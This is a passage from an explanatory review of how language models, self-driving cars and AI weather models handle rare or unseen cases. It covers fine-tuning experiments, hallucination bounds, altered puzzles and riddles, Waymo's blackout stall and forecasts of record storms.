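A model can also combine thousands of separate hints from fine-tuning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents about five unnamed cities. Each document gave only the distance or compass direction between an unnamed city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city.

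Distances can determine a location exactly. Let the vector **u** point from the centre of the Earth to the unknown city, and let **c**₁, **c**₂ and **c**₃ point to three known cities, all with length 1. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d*ᵢ the distance to city *i*, then

$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{c}_i = \cos\left(\frac{d_i}{R}\right), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

These are three linear equations for the three coordinates of **u**. They have one solution unless the known cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator. The distances in the experiment contained random errors, so the model needed more than three distances, and it had about 5,000 examples per city.

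When asked directly which city a number stood for, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model gave the correct name (Paris for City 50337, for example) 56% of the time on average across the five cities. If it had learned which five cities were in the data but not which number belonged to which, it would have scored at most 20%. When asked to choose a food eaten in the city from among foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a 57% probability.

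This is consistent with the failures with Russ and Hay. Treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris makes every distance in the training data easier to predict, so training probably pushes the model to do so. Training doesn't comparably reward a model for combining a marriage and a birthplace that appear in separate documents. The question about food does require two steps, but the model had already learned the second fact, what people in France eat, in pretraining.

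Another experiment supports this distinction. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as *x* + 14. The model could write out the definitions of most of the simpler ones and work backwards from an output to an input, which they attribute to its earlier knowledge of arithmetic. But it scored only 6% above the baseline when it had to apply two of the functions in succession.

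On every task in this study, putting the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. But the prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used thousands, and the model couldn't write out its reasoning. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 made better use of examples in the prompt than GPT-3.5 did. So although the study shows that a model can infer something from scattered examples that never state it, it doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better than prompting at combining examples.

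### What later models and written reasoning have changed

Writing out the reasoning solves much of the two-step problem, because the model can recall one fact, write it down and use it to find the next. It helps less with reversals, because a model that can't get from a mother's name to her son's has no obvious first step to write down. It could still list likely sons and recall each one's mother.

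Models may also be getting better at answering two-step questions without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that the gap in performance with and without it may be shrinking as models grow. But they used facts about real people and things, so the models might have read some of the combined answers in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues say the gap persists in recent Claude, Gemini and Mistral models, citing studies from 2024 and 2025. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists both reversals and two-step questions among the main failures. This evidence doesn't show how often the strongest models of 2026 fail when they must answer immediately.

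### Pretraining on facts and procedures

Facts about Russ and Hay are arbitrary, so a model has to learn each one, but it can use one method of calculation to answer many questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined how this difference affects what models take from pretraining. They used influence functions, the method described earlier for finding indirect evidence, to rank 5 million documents by their effect on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its reasoning.

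The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, even though some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

Documents that influenced the model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, documents that showed how to do it, in a formula or in code, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 questions. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents.

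The 5 million documents were a sample of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues may have missed rarer documents that contained the answers and had more influence. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the arithmetic was very simple. The study covered only a few kinds of mathematics.

If the result holds more widely, training data don't need to contain every calculation that a user might request. A model that has seen enough examples of how to find a slope can do so for two points that nobody has written about. But a model can't calculate the year a library opened, so some document has to state it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives separate evidence that methods and facts can come from different material. Training first on abstract, algorithm-like data, with no facts about the world, improved later training on language, code and mathematics.

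### Moving the examples into the prompt

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts it would otherwise have to recall. *Latent learning* (2025) makes a similar case for giving a model a memory of past experiences. Information learned in a model's weights may stay tied to the task in which the model learned it, but retrieving the original experience lets the model use that information for other tasks.

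A model can fail to combine related facts even when the prompt contains all of them. In an example from *StitchRAG* (2026), a question required identifying the second book in the *Maze Runner* series and then finding its publication date. The prompt contained all the necessary passages, but the model stopped at the title, *The Scorch Trials*. The model answered correctly after the system added a short sentence linking the title to the date and removed other text, making the prompt 24% shorter overall. The added sentence contained no new facts but made a connection explicit, like the worked-out inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to the training data.

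A search can also miss a passage that becomes relevant only in combination with another. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests this with collections of 700 memos, 15 of which contradict the rest. One memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches on Monday at 9, and a third that the teacher of Algebra 101 has a class on Friday at 2. The third conflicts with the first two only when they are combined. A search for text about Algebra 101 may miss the memo about Monday because it doesn't mention the course. It is more efficient to read all the memos once, build a table of who does what and when, and check each claim against it. The system in *Realize What Matters* (2026) instead reads every document several times, each time alongside the extracts it took from the others in the previous round, so a passage that seemed irrelevant at first can become relevant.

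Retrieval can't find a fact that nobody has written down. If no document mentions Hay's birthplace, a search may return many pages about Russ and Hay without giving the model the answer. A search can help with an unrecorded case only if it finds related examples that determine the answer, as the three café prices determine the price of a large tea.

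## When do related examples give no answer, or the wrong one?

Combining related examples can fail in two ways. The examples may contain no information about the missing case, as when every document about Russ and Hay leaves out Hay's birthplace. Even when the examples contain enough information, the model may give the answer to a common case that looks very similar.

### Arbitrary facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The model also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials.

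Better reasoning can fix the counting error but not the birthday error, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and finds one D. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts systematic when a learner can work them out from a rule. For example, a learner can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it down. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary because no rule gives the answer.

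Some facts can be partly inferred, because related facts narrow the possibilities. For example, if a document gives the birthday of Hay's twin, Hay's birthday is almost certainly the same. Local customs may or may not be predictable from related examples.

### The Good–Turing estimate

We can estimate how often facts missing from a training set will come up, even though nobody can list them all. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

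Suppose a collection contains 1,000 observations, each stating one person's birthday. Famous people's birthdays recur, but 150 of the observations state a birthday that appears nowhere else in the collection. Now remove one observation at random. The other 999 lack that birthday only if it was one of the 150, which has a probability of 15%. The next observation from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it states a new fact is also about 15%:

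$$P(\text{next fact is new}) \approx \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{observations}} = \frac{150}{1000} = 0.15$$

The error of this estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The estimate assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the collection consists of newspapers and users ask about their neighbours, far more than 15% of the questions will be about facts missing from the collection.

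The 15% is a share of observations, not of people. It may cover millions of people who each come up rarely. A larger collection repeats some of the old rare facts but also adds new ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of distinct items that occur exactly once stays about constant as the collection grows.

### Errors in a model that must answer

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to calculate how often a pretrained model must state falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. In their setting, the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document, and the model writes without a prompt. The model is also calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text at that same rate.

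In the birthday example, about 15% of real statements are new to the training data, so a calibrated model also devotes about 15% of its output to statements outside that data. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 15% is false. The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$H \ge M - c - 300\,\frac{F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

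where *H* is the rate of hallucination, *M* is the share of training facts seen exactly once, and *c* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. *F* is the number of true statements, *W* the number of plausible false ones, and *n* the number of training documents.

The model may still have memorised every fact that appears once in its training data. The number of such facts matters only because it shows how many others are missing.

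The result also requires that all unseen statements be equally likely, on average, to be true, so related examples must not help identify which ones are true. A looser version, which *Innovation* (2026) restates, lets the probability differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. That would allow for some weak clues in the data.

For birthdays, the formula gives nothing. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a more useful version, which also covers questions and the answer "I don't know":

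$$H \ge M - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}} - c$$

Here *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of 100 million training examples state a birthday seen only once, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. They also showed that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20%, so the minimum given by the formula could not be much higher. The formula is useful only for large data sets. For the collection of 1,000 birthdays, the third term alone is greater than 2, which puts the minimum below zero.

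Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them. If the model has to judge birthdays given for unfamiliar people, half of them right and half wrong, it can do no better than guess, so half its judgments are wrong. When it has to write the birthdays itself, nearly every answer is therefore wrong.

This version assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, that the training data contain no errors, and that users ask each question as often as it occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data are messier. The theorem doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday, or systematic facts. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent article titles, though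 models have often done so.

### When a model may decline

A program could answer questions using a stored list of answers and a calculator, respond "I don't know" to all others, and never give a false answer. It would not be calibrated, because it would respond "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Later training can reduce errors by making the model decline to answer more often.

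Common tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right 90% of the time then gains nothing on average by answering, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. This helps only if a model's confidence is lower on questions it would get wrong, which a later section covers.

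### Rare diseases

Medicine has large, checked collections of rare facts. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on the typical symptoms and causal genes of 10,892 diseases. The models generally recalled few of the recorded facts, though GPT-4 and Claude named over 60% of the genes. Both did worse on symptoms.

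The models recalled genes better than symptoms, even though a gene's name is close to an arbitrary fact. The comparison is uneven, because a gene has one standard name and a disease may have many symptoms. The models often gave symptoms that were related to the recorded ones but didn't match them. A program that ranks possible diagnoses did almost as well with the models' lists of symptoms as with the experts' lists. The models may therefore have drawn on related diseases for an approximate answer when they lacked the exact one. The study doesn't test the theorem, because that would require knowing how often each disease occurs in the training data.

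Having the facts of a case in the prompt helps but isn't always enough. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* gave four models step-by-step descriptions of patients. The models did well on a common lung disease, but much worse and less consistently on a rare disease that affects several organs. More information improved their diagnoses of the rare disease, but they still had trouble weighing the evidence when the description was complete. The study included only one disease of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found that traditional diagnostic software was more accurate than language models on rare diseases.

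These studies don't show whether a common diagnosis led the models away from the right one. To test that, researchers could take a typical case and change one decisive detail, as others have done with puzzles.

### The pull of frequent answers

R. Thomas McCoy and others predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood should not matter. They based this on the fact that the models are trained to predict the next word.

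One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cafe" becomes "pnsr". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

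A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine that a model decodes imperfectly, and that its reading of the letters favours the correct but unusual message over a common one by 20 to 1. If the common message is 100 times as frequent in the training data, the combined odds are

$$\frac{\text{unusual}}{\text{common}} = \frac{20}{1} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and the model picks the common message. This is sensible if the input is garbled, because a garbled message is more often an ordinary sentence than a strange one. It leads to errors when the input is exact and the model just hasn't used all of it.

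Reasoning weakens the pull. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. On the cipher, it got 47% of the least likely messages right and 92% of the most likely. It did far better than older models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time using the second letter of each word and 100% of the time using the first, though it used many more tokens on the second-letter version.

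A difference in accuracy reappeared on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded unlikely messages less accurately with a shift of 12 than with the more common shift of 13.

### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to become one colour, the counts of the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between those counts must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3.

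In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15. There are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon. The answer is yes, and finding it takes no mathematics. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it still worked through the remainders from the original puzzle and never mentioned pairing the chameleons.

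The researchers made 97 puzzles easy in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 93.8% on the originals to 62.9% on the easy versions, and o3's fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. To test whether the resemblance to the originals caused the errors, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy versions as different stories with the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
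|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The resemblance therefore caused some of the errors but not all, since even o3 missed a fifth of the supposedly obvious answers in the new stories. On these 64 puzzles, o3 was no longer worse at the easy versions than at the originals.

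Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same kind of error with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models repeated remembered solutions that no longer applied, which the researchers called phantom recall. Prompting for structured reasoning reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

Riddles give an even simpler before-and-after example. In one of them, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models and 100 people on 30 such pairs:

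| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| **People** | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more of the riddles did better on the originals. The better models could recite a riddle, the more likely they were to get its altered version wrong.

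The models had to answer with one sentence of explanation and no extended reasoning, which probably made them do worse. The wording may also have misled them, since people seldom ask "How is that possible?" about something ordinary. But the people in the study read the same words and mostly gave the literal answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest models in the study, had the smallest drop, while Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as new, had one of the largest.

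### Should you walk to the car wash?

In early 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. People often ask whether to walk or drive a short distance, and walking is usually good advice, but on this errand the car has to come along.

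*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models favoured each answer when they had to reply without reasoning first. Six favoured walking 100 metres to the car wash under all six wordings of the question. Their average odds in favour of walking were between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the part about washing the car had smaller effects, not always in the same direction.

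The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. As the distance grew, the models' preference for walking weakened for both destinations. The car wash lowered this preference by roughly the same amount at every distance, so those six models didn't switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km.

The correct answer depends on how distance and destination interact. Distance should matter for a coffee shop but not for a car wash. The models instead added the separate effects of distance and destination.

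For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions in which an irrelevant number distracts from a plan that can't work, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 44.5% and 41.2%.

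Models from 2026 still make this kind of error, though newer versions make it less often. The scores don't show how often it happens in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that had already fooled a model. Models that failed could often explain the obstacle when asked about it directly, without the distracting task, so lack of knowledge isn't the main cause. GLM-5.1 noticed the obstacle but went along with the plan anyway on 44% of the questions. Adding short instructions to the prompt prevented many of the errors without retraining.

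### Why rare scenes dominate the remaining risk in driving

Self-driving cars face both problems, in scenes with no close precedent and in scenes that look ordinary but aren't. Their developers usually fix errors in common scenes first, because those errors appear early and often in the data. Rare scenes then cause a growing share of the remaining accidents.

This share can be large. In a hypothetical billion miles of driving, common scenes make up 99.9% of the miles and have one crash per 100 million miles, while rare scenes make up the other 0.1% and have one crash per 10,000 miles. That gives about 10 crashes in common scenes and 100 in rare ones, so making common driving perfect would prevent only about 9% of the crashes.

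If 150 of 1,000 unusual events in a fleet's records are the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that the next unusual event has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. This percentage depends on how finely the developers sort events. "Object on the road" has many examples, while "mattress on a wet bridge" may have only one. A new kind of event isn't necessarily dangerous. If a car brakes correctly for boxes and branches, it will probably brake for a mattress.

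### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

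Waymo's software already had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

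A single dark junction was therefore familiar, but so many at once were new. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. Those power cuts gave no warning because waits stay short until requests arrive faster than the company can answer them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can answer ten requests a minute. If five arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. The next section covers a similar problem in weather forecasting, storms stronger than any on record.

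Records of single junctions can't reveal this problem, because it comes from an interaction between cars that share the same support. Someone could have calculated the backlog from related facts, namely the limit, the number of cars and how often each one asked for confirmation, but only if they had asked about the whole fleet.

Some of the individual junctions may also have been unfamiliar. Waymo mentions gridlock and police officers directing traffic, and a junction with both is different from a quiet one with a dark signal. It reports how many signals its cars crossed but not how many requests they made or how many cars were stranded, so outsiders can't calculate how often a car failed at a junction for reasons other than the queue.

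Waymo's planned software update will give its cars information about power cuts in the region. A car can then treat a dark traffic signal as one of hundreds caused by the same power cut, so it should need to request confirmation less often before crossing.

### What simulated rare scenes can add

A simulator can combine familiar parts that no car has encountered together, such as an unlit traffic light, a police officer and an approaching fire engine. It can also repeat the scene thousands of times with small changes, which gives a model the varied examples it needs to handle unseen combinations.

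The simulator's designers still have to include whatever makes the scene difficult. Before the San Francisco power cut, a simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. To reveal the backlog, the simulation would have needed hundreds of cars and a limit on how fast the company could answer their requests. Designers can also misjudge how people behave, for example by making every simulated driver take turns politely at a four-way stop.

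Simulated scenes also change how often each situation appears in training. If almost every dark traffic signal in the simulator comes with a hidden danger, the car may learn to stop at all of them, much as the language models treated every riddle as a trick question. Developers therefore also need to include ordinary versions of the rare scenes, and to use real driving records to estimate how common each version is.

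## Can a weather model forecast an event stronger than any in its records?

Weather models allow a cleaner test than large language models, whose full training data outsiders rarely know. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a public archive that combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere. Researchers can look up the strongest storm in the archive, delete every storm above a chosen strength and train a new model on the rest. They can then test it on new weather instead of inventing test cases.

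An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input:

$$x(t + 6\text{ hours}) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here *x* is a set of global maps of quantities such as pressure, wind and humidity, *M* is the network and θ is its set of weights. Physics-based models also forecast in steps, but they calculate each step from equations for the motion of air. Those equations apply to record storms as well as ordinary ones, while a network learns only from the examples in the archive.

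### Deleting the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after learning only from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. In ERA5, pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher on the five-step hurricane scale, and pressure below 970 hPa to Category 5.

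The team made five training sets and trained five models on each, with different random starting weights. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Randomly thinned | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
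| No strong cyclones | All times with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) | Far too weak |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Times with such a cyclone in that basin | Much better in that basin than with no strong cyclones at all |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Times with such a cyclone in that basin | Much better in that basin than with no strong cyclones at all |

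The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The researchers ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts for each of the first three training sets.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day. Models with strong cyclones in their training data forecast this about a day late, but nearly all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5 strength. In all the forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa over five days.

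The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the models trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day. Then, near 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

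These models therefore went slightly beyond their tropical training range, but less than halfway from 988 to 970 hPa. The jump was large because the team had removed Category 3, 4 and 5 storms from the training data. A model trained on Category 4 storms might forecast a weak Category 5, but the experiment didn't test this.

The forecasts looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them showed that they were wrong. The usual scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. Winds over a large area mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

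### Which other storms helped?

Models trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin, but with those from other basins, forecast strengthening for every Category 5 cyclone tested in the missing basin. Many of the forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, these models did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. About half the cyclones that the team deleted from the worldwide set were in the Western Pacific, compared with about 9% in the North Atlantic.

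A Category 5 cyclone in the missing basin is a combination of strength and location absent from these models' training data. Sun and colleagues found the models' success somewhat surprising because the input maps implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

Strong winter storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressure often falls below 988 hPa and the team had left them in every training set. The network had trained on values such as 985 hPa, but only as part of a different pattern. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from warm, moist air that rises and releases heat as its water vapour condenses. Its strongest winds are close to the centre, and they increase as the pressure falls. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds can be light even where the pressure is very low.

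The team also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a cyclone, the pressure force pushes air towards the centre, while the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation have the opposite effect. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, these effects nearly cancel:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

*Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* a number that depends on latitude. For example, with a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre and at 20 degrees latitude, *Z* has to rise by about 5 metres for each kilometre farther from the centre.

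Cyclones in ERA5 obey this law, but the forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The models trained on all the data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so breaking the law doesn't explain why the models trained without strong cyclones failed. Forcing a network to obey the law might not help it forecast unprecedented storms.

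FourCastNet is older and simpler than current models, and the team chose it partly because training it took little computing power. They speculate that other models have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. An earlier experiment with a much simpler system found a similar weakness. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), Scher and Messori trained a neural network in 2019 on the Lorenz equations, a standard simple model of chaotic motion. The network reproduced the motion almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it, but did very badly on any part they had left out.

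### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused insured losses of about 3 billion dollars. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2020. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such rain falls on Dubai about once in 150 years, with an uncertainty range from 38 to more than 100,000 years.

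Three AI models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, were trained on archives that ended before the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS each forecast a peak of more than 50 mm, and their totals for the whole storm were about 10% and 15% too low. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm. FuXi got the time and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

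FuXi's improvement suggests that its main problem wasn't the rarity of the rain. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which researchers call spectral bias. Training can make this worse, because a forecast that puts a heavy shower slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for rain that didn't fall and once for rain it missed. Spreading the rain over a wider area reduces the penalty but also lowers the peak. In FuXi, this smoothing gets much worse the further ahead it forecasts.

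Dubai had previously had northward winds as strong and humidity as high as during the storm. But the records contained no case of so much moisture moving north at once, which requires strong wind and high humidity together.

### Extrapolation or translocation?

A model could use either of two methods to forecast 60 mm of rain for a place that has never had more than 33 mm. In extrapolation, the model continues the pattern from weaker local storms past the local maximum. In translocation, it applies what it has learned from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong as the one it is forecasting. Translocation combines a familiar place with a familiar storm, much like the earlier section's method of treating an out-of-range value as a known case plus a known difference.

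Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unprecedented event. A regional event exceeds the local record, but the training data contain similar events at least as strong in other regions. A global event is stronger than any event of its kind anywhere in the data, so only a global event rules out translocation.

The Dubai rain was a regional event. The team searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north for cases of more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours near winter storms of the same type. They found many, the heaviest reaching 126 mm.

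To test whether GraphCast had relied on such storms, they took data from 2008 to 2017, capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left Dubai's own records unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They argued that the change should make no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms. But its forecast for the 2024 storm fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. It still forecast the pressure and winds correctly, and its global scores hardly changed across 72 test dates.

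This is good evidence for translocation, but Sun and colleagues don't claim it is unambiguous. For that, they would have to delete the stronger storms from the training data and retrain GraphCast from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, which would take a lot of computing power. They also couldn't run the fine-tuning test on AIFS.

Capping also differs from deleting because the altered data still contain storms with strong winds and plenty of moisture, but with too little rain, so the network learns a false rule about such storms. Its lower forecast for Dubai shows that rules learned from other regions affect forecasts there. It doesn't directly show that the original forecast would have failed if the data had contained no heavier storms elsewhere.

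The team also calculated how much a small change in the weather in each part of the world would alter GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai. Nearby weather mattered most, but the forecast also depended slightly on distant regions. This shows only that the network can use distant information. Since GraphCast uses many of the same weights everywhere, it could also apply a rule learned in one region to another without using distant weather. Storms in Dubai and Florida may have similar internal vectors, in which case translocation would amount to interpolation inside the network, but Sun and colleagues call this idea speculative.

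They found no evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast underestimated even storms within the range of its training data. For the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023, which reached about 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. But smoothing may have caused much of this error and could also have hidden a small ability to extrapolate.

### Record heat, cold and wind

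A few famous storms are too small a sample to show how often a method works, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every local record over land, outside Antarctica, in two test years. They counted a record when a value went beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for that grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat records because it breaks records in neighbouring cells at the same time.

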